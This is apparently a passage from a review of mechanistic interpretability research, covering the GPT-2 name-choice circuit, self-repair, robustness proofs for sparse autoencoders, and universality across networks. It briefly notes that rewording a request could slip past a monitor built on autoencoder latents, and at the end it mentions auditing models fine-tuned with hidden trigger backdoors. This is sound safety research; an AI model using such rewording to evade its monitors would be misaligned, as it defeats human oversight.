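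Money is also at stake. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Tests by people outside Goodfire therefore deserve extra weight. inneratom-ai plans to check the 90% estimate directly by labelling neurons.

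### From readable neurons to a readable model

Readable neurons would remove several of the problems with dictionaries. A model's neurons are fixed, so two researchers studying the same model can't get different lists by using different random seeds, and neither has to choose how many neurons there are. Because the neurons are the MLP layer, an account that includes all of them leaves none of the unexplained error that every autoencoder leaves.

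Readable neurons wouldn't rule out superposition elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find it in the residual stream but not among the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile, and that compression is much more necessary in the stream. She also notes that a method for dividing a model's weights into simpler parts found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

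GPT-3's size shows the need for compression. If each of its 96 layers has four neurons for every dimension of the residual stream, the model has 384 output vectors per dimension, and most of them have to overlap. So even if every neuron is perfectly readable, some of the connections between neurons will be interference weights, which researchers will still have to filter out. Attention heads also need their own explanation.

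Combinations of neurons may be the largest remaining problem. A thousand neurons can form more than 166 million groups of three, so a model could store far more facts than it has neurons by using a different group for each fact. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that the neurons in each group are usually related to the fact, which makes the group easier to recognise than an arbitrary code. But a list of neurons doesn't show which groups the model uses, or what happens when several groups are active together.

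Even if only 3% of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a token were not understood, that would leave over 8,000 unexplained neurons for every token. Most of them might hardly matter to a given answer, but a researcher would have to show that for that answer. Similarly, a reader can spend weeks working out what a compiled program does, even with a manual that explains every instruction.

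## Can the account of one circuit be finished?

Following a single circuit through several years of research shows how hard it is to explain how a network's parts work together. The best candidate is the circuit that the language model GPT-2 small uses to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described this circuit, and Barez and colleagues list it among the early results that extended the study of circuits from image models to language models. Other researchers have returned to it repeatedly.

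### How GPT-2 small picks the name

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues tested it on 100,000 sentences made by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two scores, called the logit difference, was 3.56. A gap that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

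They measured everything by this gap, so their account covers how the model chooses between Mary and John, but not why it writes a name at all. The model assigned the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same task, reports the model's accuracy as 79.7%, presumably under a stricter rule for what counts as right.

A person could do the task by listing the names so far, crossing out any name that appears twice, and giving the one that's left. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 heads carry out roughly these steps. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

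| Type of head | Number | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record its position |
| Previous token | 2 | Word after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Find that record and use it to point to the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Final "to" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
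| Name mover | 3 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Final "to" | Raise the score of "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of patching that lets the change reach only one chosen later part of the model. The replacement values came from sentences containing three unrelated names. They first looked for heads that directly changed the final scores and found the name movers. Then they looked for heads that changed where the name movers attend, and continued this way back to the names.

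They also tested what individual heads do. In over 95% of cases, a name mover that attended only to a given name would have that name among its top five output tokens, compared with under 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads turned out to send two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in outputs from sentences where one signal was wrong. The results roughly fit a simple formula:

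logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99n

Here the position signal p is 1 when correct and −1 when it points to Mary's position. The name signal n is 1 when correct, 0 when it carries an unrelated name and −1 when it carries "Mary". When the name signal is correct but the position signal is wrong, the formula predicts −1.32 and the measured value was −0.99, so the model ranks "John" above "Mary". The model therefore rules out the repeated name mostly by its position, which the three-step summary leaves out.

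### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the 26 heads could do the task without the others, which they call faithfulness. They replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences built from the same template but with three different names. This average keeps the grammar but removes information about which name appears twice. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87% of the full model's.

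A circuit can pass that test and still leave out half the mechanism. If a model has two separate routes to the answer, either one alone will look faithful. The second test, completeness, therefore removes the same set of heads K from both the circuit C and the full model M, and compares the remaining logit differences, F:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

This difference should be small for every choice of K, and it was for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when Wang and colleagues built up K one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference. The sets found this way mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what they had in common.

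The third test, minimality, checks for heads that don't belong in the circuit. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a case where removing it mattered, usually after they had removed other heads of its class. Removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, though for some heads the change was barely above 1%.

They also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. It did worse than the larger circuit on completeness when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, but the two did about equally badly under the targeted search. So we can't tell from a faithfulness score which circuit is the better explanation.

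Both circuits leave out the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues never switched off in these tests. The model could still do the task with any one MLP after the first switched off, but not with all of them off. Wang and colleagues also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

### When removing a part changes little

Surprisingly, the logit difference dropped by only 5% when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers. This was because backup heads, which had done little until then, raised the score of "Mary".

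A small example shows what this does to ablation. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to Mary's score, and a backup head adds nothing while the name mover is working but adds 2 when it's missing:

| Removed | From the name mover | From the backup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Name mover | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Backup | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the name mover alone lowers the score by 1, although it was contributing 3. Removing the backup alone changes nothing, but removing both heads lowers the score by 3. Ranking heads by removing them one at a time would therefore underrate the name mover and miss the backup.

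Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks with spare parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They removed one attention layer at a time while the model completed facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In their examples, a single later attention layer made up for part of the removed layer's contribution, while the other attention layers hardly changed.

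In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the search to individual heads and ordinary text. They found this compensation, which they call self-repair, in several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it was so strong that removing a head improved the prediction.

Some of the self-repair comes from LayerNorm rather than from backup components. LayerNorm rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes its final scores. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so LayerNorm scales up everything that remains, including the other evidence for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect accounts for 30% of self-repair. That share of the apparent resilience is a side effect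 of removing the head.

They also found that the backup heads sometimes move names on more general text, even when nobody has removed anything. The heads start doing so on the original task too if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Perhaps several heads can move names, and the earliest one usually does it and leaves a signal that it's done. This would make the circuit easier to understand, because the model would need no special mechanism for failures that never occur. But the idea doesn't cover every head, since induction heads and previous token heads don't seem to have such replacements.

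Rushing and Nanda think self-repair does limited harm to circuit finding, because a few parts usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. Heads near the cut-off are harder to classify reliably, and this circuit has several of them, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backup heads with a threshold they describe as arbitrary.

### What the negative heads are for

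The two negative name movers were the strangest part of the original account because they make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedging keeps the model from being confidently wrong. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found a more specific explanation in *Copy Suppression* by studying one of the two heads, 10.7, on ordinary text.

Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict a second "love" because that word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score as the next word, which makes "war" more likely. In general, when the model is about to repeat a word, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and makes the repetition less likely. In the sentence about John and Mary, the name movers copy "Mary", so the head suppresses "Mary" too, though not by enough to change the answer.

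McDougall and colleagues checked the copy-suppression account against the head's weights as well as its behaviour. For about 85% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. They still couldn't say exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

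This revisit simplified the account more than any other. It replaced a role specific to a task about names with a rule that holds across ordinary text. It also explained some of the self-repair, because a head that suppresses copying has nothing to suppress once the name movers are removed. Rushing and Nanda give the example of one part that adds x to a score and a later part that responds by subtracting 0.7x. If x is 1, removing the first part lowers the score by only 0.3.

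Negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair on this task. The backup heads work differently. They attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it. McDougall and colleagues described this behaviour but couldn't fully explain what triggers it.

Some heads probably don't have such a tidy description. Sharkey and colleagues point out that attention heads, like neurons, can have several unrelated functions. Researchers knew induction heads as heads that continue repeated sequences, but in this circuit they unexpectedly serve as pointers to a position.

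In newer models, later parts may also undo the output of earlier ones much more widely. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) reports that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in five of the seven model families studied, without any ablation. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of one layer and the next was about −0.2. If the two outputs are equally long vectors, the second layer removes a fifth of what the first wrote. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

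They found no such pattern in GPT-2. The most studied circuit may therefore come from a model that is easier to follow than its successors, because in the other families a head's contribution may partly disappear one layer later.

### How much does the score depend on the test?

The 87% figure depends heavily on how one measures it, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by switching off whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead switched off individual connections, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with values from another prompt instead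 of averages.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after the circuit's is divided by the model's. If the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1, averaging first gives 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to about 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that scores on individual prompts varied very widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so this circuit is one of those that match a model only on average.

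Methods can disagree about whether a connection matters without one being clearly wrong, even when the algorithm is known. Miller and colleagues tested this on tiny transformers that a program had compiled from known instructions. One of these transformers computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Swapping in activations from another input preserves that information, so the connection seems unnecessary, but setting the activations to zero destroys it, so the connection seems essential.

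Both answers are right, because swapping, unlike zero ablation, ignores whatever the inputs have in common. Their disagreement therefore isn't evidence of hidden complexity in the network. It does mean that a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing exactly how it was measured, and Miller and colleagues found that seven earlier studies had each used a different method.

### A prompt that should break the circuit

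An explanation should also predict failures. If GPT-2 rules out every repeated name, a sentence that repeats both names should leave it with no name to choose. Wang and colleagues tested this with sentences in which Mary appears twice as well as John. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from about 1%. Adding another mention of John instead had no such effect. The circuit correctly predicted a weakness, but the model still did much better than guessing between the two names.

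Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They inserted "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, and in a harder version added a third mention of Mary. They ran both the full model and the original circuit:

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as share of model |
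|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

Because of how it was tested, the circuit did better than the model on exactly the prompts where it should have failed. In the original circuit, the heads that detect duplicates receive input only from the second "John", because no other word mattered on the original prompts. When researchers test the circuit, they switch off all other inputs to these heads. The heads then can't detect that Mary also appears twice, so they always mark John as the name to avoid, which happens to be correct.

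In the full model, nothing hides the second "Mary", and one S-inhibition head, for example, splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits on the new prompts. The circuits they found used all the original heads and added connections from the extra names. They shared 92% of their connections with the original circuit when "Mary" appeared twice, and 85% when it appeared three times.

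This revisit showed that the algorithm is more complicated than the three-step summary, which is wrong as a general rule because the model can often choose correctly when both names repeat. But the model uses the same heads across these variations, so one list of parts covers them and researchers don't have to start again for each. The next section covers whether the heads also serve quite different tasks.

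The list of heads has therefore held up better than the explanation of what they compute together. Researchers know most of the heads that matter on Wang and colleagues' templates, but they still have to run the model to learn its preference on a new sentence about John and Mary.

### Is there only one right explanation?

More work might close these gaps, but it might also produce several finished accounts that disagree. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested this on networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation.

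One such function is "exactly one of A and B is true". A network could compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the same output for all four possible inputs, so behaviour alone can't show which one the network uses. The study found that several different algorithms could pass its causal tests on the same network, although researchers hope that intervening on the intermediate steps will distinguish between such algorithms. A single algorithm could also match several different parts of the network's activation space.

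This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say what the network is really doing. It matters less for predicting or controlling the network, if every remaining explanation gives the same predictions. But explanations whose predictions match on all the tested inputs can differ on new ones, and a language model, unlike a tiny logical network, has far too many inputs to test. Requiring an explanation to meet several criteria, as Wang and colleagues did, rules out some candidates but doesn't guarantee that only one remains.

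Checking all the candidates is also impractical in a real model. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets to test for completeness, so Wang and colleagues had to sample them. Each additional head doubles the number of possible circuits, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads can form about 2 × 10⁴³, even ignoring the connections between them.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study the problem formally in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. Complexity theory describes how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, usually in the worst case. If a problem is hard in that sense, no fast method is likely to solve every instance of it, but many instances may still be easy. Wang and colleagues found a useful circuit by tracing a few strong effects backwards, without searching through all the possibilities. This approach couldn't guarantee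 that they had found everything, and their own targeted search showed that they had missed something.

Some researchers are trying to supply such guarantees. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents a way to find circuits with provable properties in vision models.

### What a proof can cover

Proofs for language models have so far dealt with a narrower question. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) is about networks trained to stand in for parts of a model, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A transcoder imitates what an MLP layer does to its input, using a few active latents. Attribution graphs, covered in a later section, also rely on such replacements. Ladner and Althoff prove limits on how far a replacement can stray from the layer it replaces. They don't prove that interpretation is impossible, despite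 the paper's title.

The researchers first reworded sentences and compared the 20 most active latents before and after. In GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, replacing one word with a synonym left roughly 11 of the 20 in place, averaged over the layers, and a full paraphrase left about 5. In GPT-2's transcoders, about 18 and 14 remained. In one example, a sentence about culturing a pathogen activated latents for pathogens, while a reworded version activated latents for workplace culture. A safety monitor that relied on the pathogen latents would have missed the reworded version.

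The proof works on one layer at a time:

1. Collect the layer's activations on many rewordings of a sentence.
2. Draw a region that contains all of them and everything in between.
3. Use a verification program to find a number δ such that, anywhere in the region, no coordinate of the replacement's output differs from the right value by more than δ.

For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, δ was below 1 for a typical sentence. That isn't especially reassuring, because rewording a sentence can change the model's own residual stream by as much. The bounds got worse in later layers. Direct searches for bad inputs also found larger errors there, so the program's conservative estimates don't explain the whole increase.

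Training the layer 6 autoencoder with these tests in mind reduced δ by about 90%. Even so, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee survival under rewording for only two or three of the top 20 latents. They think this is partly due to GPT-2 itself, because replacing one word with a synonym changes its predicted next token 21% of the time. If the model processes the original and reworded sentences differently, a faithful replacement should also have different latents for them.

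These guarantees depend on the region, which Ladner and Althoff build separately at each layer from sampled rewordings because their program can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model. A single proof covering all the layers would require each region to contain everything the previous layer could produce, but the region at layer 6 was about five times too small. Even if δ were small, the latents' labels could still be wrong.

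In another respect, the bounds may be too pessimistic, because the region includes activations that no real sentence produces. A researcher studying ordinary text may almost never meet the worst case, but someone trying to get a request past a monitor can keep rewording the request until they find it.

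## Do findings from one network hold in others?

Two networks can follow the same algorithm with different attention heads, or contain similar neurons but use them differently, so findings from one network may not hold in another. This matters because researchers spent years on one circuit in one small model, and that work would be more valuable if it also partly explained other networks.

### Adding on a circle

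Small networks trained on a single arithmetic task are the easiest to compare. A common task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. It memorised those pairs first, and learned to answer the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

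The trained network arranges the numbers 0 to 112 around five circles. On the first circle, going from one number to the next takes 14/113 of a turn, and on the others it takes 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113. To add 100 and 50, which make 37 modulo 113, the network does the following:

1. It looks up the position of each number. On the first circle, 100 is 44/113 of the way round and 50 is 22/113 of the way round.
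2. It adds the two angles, which gives 66/113. The attention and MLP layers do this with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching one for sines.
3. It compares the result with the position of every possible answer and scores each answer by the cosine of the angle between them. The number 37 is exactly 66/113 of the way round, so it scores 1.
4. It adds up the scores from all five circles.

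If all the circles count equally, which is a slight simplification, three of the possible answers score as follows:

| Answer | Circle 14 | Circle 35 | Circle 41 | Circle 42 | Circle 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The first circle can barely tell 37 from 45, because they are neighbours on it. The second circle puts them almost opposite each other.

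This formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, predictions on unseen pairs improved slightly. Removing the five frequencies made the network's predictions no better than chance, while removing all the others improved them a little. Very few explanations of a network are this complete, so modular addition is a good test of whether findings hold in other networks, because researchers know exactly what to look for.

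### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) soon found something else when they trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and seemed to use the method above, which they call the clock. The other had its attention fixed to weigh both numbers equally, which makes it hard to multiply cosines.

That network takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and so do 0 and 4, and 10 and 6. The midpoints of these pairs all lie on one line through the centre of the clock face. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can get the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The region around each line looks like two opposite slices of pizza.

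The pizza method has a weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The output scores should therefore depend on how far apart the two numbers are. With w as the angle of one step around the circle, the formulas for answer c are:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is 0.87 for inputs 1 and 3, and zero for inputs 1 and 7. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network at a time, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. They also devised a measure that is low when the correct answer's score depends mainly on the distance between the inputs. It was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

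A small change in architecture seemed to produce a different algorithm from the same data. If that happens with a task as simple as addition, it's hard to be hopeful that findings from one language model will hold in others.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They downloaded one trained network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues, grouped the MLP neurons by frequency, and examined the neurons' inputs. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation within the group they plotted, and the points formed a filled disc. Adding two points on a circle produces this shape, so the supposed clock network also contained the pizza structure.

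They then trained several hundred networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. In both kinds of network, the two numbers were usually equal or close together. The two distributions differed by about 0.02 on a standard measure where 0 means identical. By contrast, in a third kind of network, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together, the points formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, in four dimensions.

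The authors still count the torus as part of the same family, because flattening it in the right way produces the disc. This is mathematically true, but the flattening loses information. Every point on the torus identifies both inputs, while pairs of nearly opposite numbers all land near the centre of the disc, where the network has trouble telling them apart.

I don't think the two papers contradict each other as much as the later one suggests.

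Zhong and colleagues scored how the networks' outputs behave, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues scored mainly what enters the first layer of neurons. Two networks can match in what enters that layer and still differ in how well they handle numbers that are far apart.

### One algorithm for every group?

Modular addition is the simplest example of a group, which in mathematics is a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards are another group, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), proposed that networks handle any group by a generalised version of the circle method, with matrices in place of rotations. They found that networks drew on the same family of solutions, but that each network learned an arbitrary selection from it.

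Stander and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and reached a different conclusion. Their networks seemed to track sets of shuffles, called cosets, that share a property, such as moving card 1 to position 3. If the first shuffle does this and the second moves the card in position 3 to position 5, the combined shuffle moves card 1 to position 5. Enough facts like this identify the combined shuffle.

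Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tested the competing explanations by using each to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. Neither of the earlier explanations gave a useful guarantee. Their own, which combined elements of both, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on five-card shuffles. The explanation may still be right for the other 55%, but nobody had shown that it was enough to account for their accuracy.

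McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks share one algorithm when it is described abstractly enough. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only positive whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

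The number 113 is prime, so it has no factors to use in this way, but groups of neighbouring numbers on the circles can serve as an approximate substitute. On circle 14, the numbers closest to 37 are 29 and 45, followed by 21 and 53. On circle 35, the closest are 79 and 108, followed by 8 and 66. Neurons tuned to either neighbourhood narrow down the answer, and 37 is the only number in both. McCracken and colleagues call such neighbourhoods approximate cosets. On this account, clock and pizza networks are two ways of finding where several approximate cosets overlap.

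The description is loose, but it makes a prediction. Suppose a network has to choose among n answers and picks m frequencies at random. With probability at least ρ, the right answer will beat every wrong one by more than a share δ of the highest possible score if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Six frequencies are enough for a 90% chance of a margin of one tenth when there are 113 possible answers, and 11 are enough when there are 113,000. The number of frequencies in trained clock, pizza and MLP networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of n, the number of possible answers. The exception is MLPs with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding, which use about n/2 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

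They didn't test groups between modular addition and shuffles, and they relied on Stander and colleagues' results for shuffles. McCracken and Moisescu-Pareja are joint first authors of both papers that unify the clock and pizza algorithms, so the second paper doesn't independently confirm the first.

Two studies extend the circle method to new settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model (a type of network that generates images) that had to produce a picture of the answer. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the method to modular multiplication, which had looked much messier because networks seemed to use every frequency at once.

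The mess came from analysing multiplication with a tool suited to addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, multiplication becomes addition on a circle, and the network's frequencies are sparse again. In this case, a finding from one task did make the next one easier to understand, once someone had worked out how to arrange the numbers.

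### Ordinary addition in language models

Language models learn to add from text, and published accounts of how they do it seem incompatible at first. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder, and many of them together support the right answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight axis with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. They think the models add by a version of the clock method, although they did not determine exactly how the MLP layers carry it out.

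*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is around 92. Another computes that the sum ends in 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95.

The accounts have more in common than their names suggest:

| Account | What settles the rough size | What settles the last digit |
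|---|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics | Neurons for ranges of results | Neurons for remainders |
| Helix | The straight axis and the circle of 100 | The circles of 2, 5 and 10 |
| Lindsey and colleagues | The approximate path | The exact path |

A neuron that fires for results ending in 5 could be responding to one point on the circle of 10. The first two studies also examined some of the same models, including GPT-J, so at least part of their disagreement comes from how they describe the models rather than from differences between the models.

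But the agreement in the table is to be expected, because any method that adds correctly has to get both the size and the last digit right. The table doesn't help resolve the main disagreement between the accounts, which is whether a model has a general procedure or a large collection of special cases. The answer matters a great deal for predicting which sums the model will get wrong.

There is better evidence of reuse within a single model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for adding a 6 and a 9 also fire in text that contains no explicit sums, such as when the model has to work out the year a journal volume was published. As an earlier section described, Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition to count months.

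Using a different tool can also change the explanation researchers reach for the same model and task. Hanna and colleagues (2023) found neurons in GPT-2 small that help complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" by favouring years later than the first one. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studied the same task using cross-layer transcoders, which replace the MLP layers with dictionaries whose latents can write to several later layers.

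Goodfire's result is at best a partial replication. Its dictionary had latents for large numbers, one of which also responded to a later date in Roman numerals. But the most influential latent favoured high numbers whatever the first year was, so it would support 62 even when the first year was 90. Another worked only when the first year was between 6 and 14. The neurons in the original study adjusted to the first year much more clearly. Goodfire chose the latents using a single prompt about 1711, which may explain why some were so specialised. Its replacement model also matched GPT-2's next token only 59% of the time.

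### Heads that keep their jobs

Induction heads are probably the most widely replicated finding about language models. If a text contains "Vernon Petrov" and later "Vernon", an induction head attends to the word after the first "Vernon" and makes "Petrov" more likely as the next word. It relies on a previous-token head, as in the circuit for John and Mary. Because the rule doesn't depend on the particular words, researchers can look for induction heads by feeding a model the same random tokens twice in a row and checking where each head attends.

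Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found induction heads in transformers of many sizes. The heads appeared early in training, during a short period in which the models also became much better at in-context learning, or using earlier text to improve their predictions. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. They had strong causal evidence for this in small models without MLPs, but mostly correlational evidence in large ones.

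Induction heads have held up better than the proposal that they drive in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them with function vector heads, which carry a summary of the task. For example, when a prompt lists words and their opposites, function vector heads produce a signal that can make the model give opposites even on a prompt with no examples. Across 12 models, removing function vector heads impaired learning from examples more than removing induction heads did, especially in the larger models.

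Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts tokens late and early in a text, whereas Yin and Steinhardt tested accuracy on tasks with a few examples. The two kinds of head are connected, though, since many function vector heads behave like induction heads earlier in training. So one can expect to find induction heads in a new model, but not assume that they play the role earlier researchers attributed to them.

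Heads can also serve more than one task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the circuit in GPT-2 medium that picks "Mary" over "John" with one that answers questions about the colours of objects on a table. The two circuits shared about 78% of their heads, whereas two random sets of two dozen heads, drawn from the model's 384, would share only one or two.

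They then used what they knew about the first task to improve GPT-2 medium's performance on the second. The model got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, and some heads that rule out wrong names on the first task weren't doing the equivalent job for colours. Adjusting four heads so that the circuit worked more like the one for names raised accuracy to 93.7%. This is much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the 78% overlap, which could be a coincidence of how the researchers drew the circuits. The repair would have failed if the shared heads had been doing something else.

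Particular heads are less stable during training than the algorithms they carry out. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Abilities and the types of head that support them appeared after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes. Individual heads sometimes stopped doing a job and others took it over, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. A list of which heads do which jobs in one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next, even if the jobs haven't changed.

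### Neurons and latents in different models

Single neurons show the least agreement. In *Universal neurons in GPT2 language models*, Wes Gurnee and others (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through each model and calculated how closely each neuron's activations tracked those of every neuron in the other models. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had consistent counterparts. The neurons with counterparts included some that fire on medical text and one that makes the model less likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050.

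Cammarata claims only that neurons are readable, which could be true even if they differ between models. A search for matching pairs will also miss much of what two models share if a function performed by one neuron in the first model is spread across several in the second. But the low figure limits how much work readable neurons would save, because a catalogue of one model's neurons would be of little direct use for a second model trained from scratch.

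Results from dictionaries are more hopeful. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, which summarizes work by Bricken and colleagues, describes the features they found as "largely universal between different models", though those models were tiny and had only one layer. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) studied larger models in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*. They paired latents that fire on the same tokens, then tested whether the paired latents are arranged similarly in the two models, for instance whether latents that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. The arrangements matched much better than for random pairs, particularly in the middle layers.

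Two models can get a high score of this kind even when many of their individual latents differ, because the score measures how the latents that could be paired relate to one another, not what each one does in the model. Since two dictionaries for the same model often differ, some of the mismatch between models must come from the dictionaries.

Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further, is an easier case because both versions have the same neurons in the same places. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron before fine-tuning. Researchers had deliberately given these models unwanted behaviours, such as a hidden response to a trigger or broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow task. The fine-tuned models mostly reused functions that their neurons had acquired in pretraining, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden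 behaviour.

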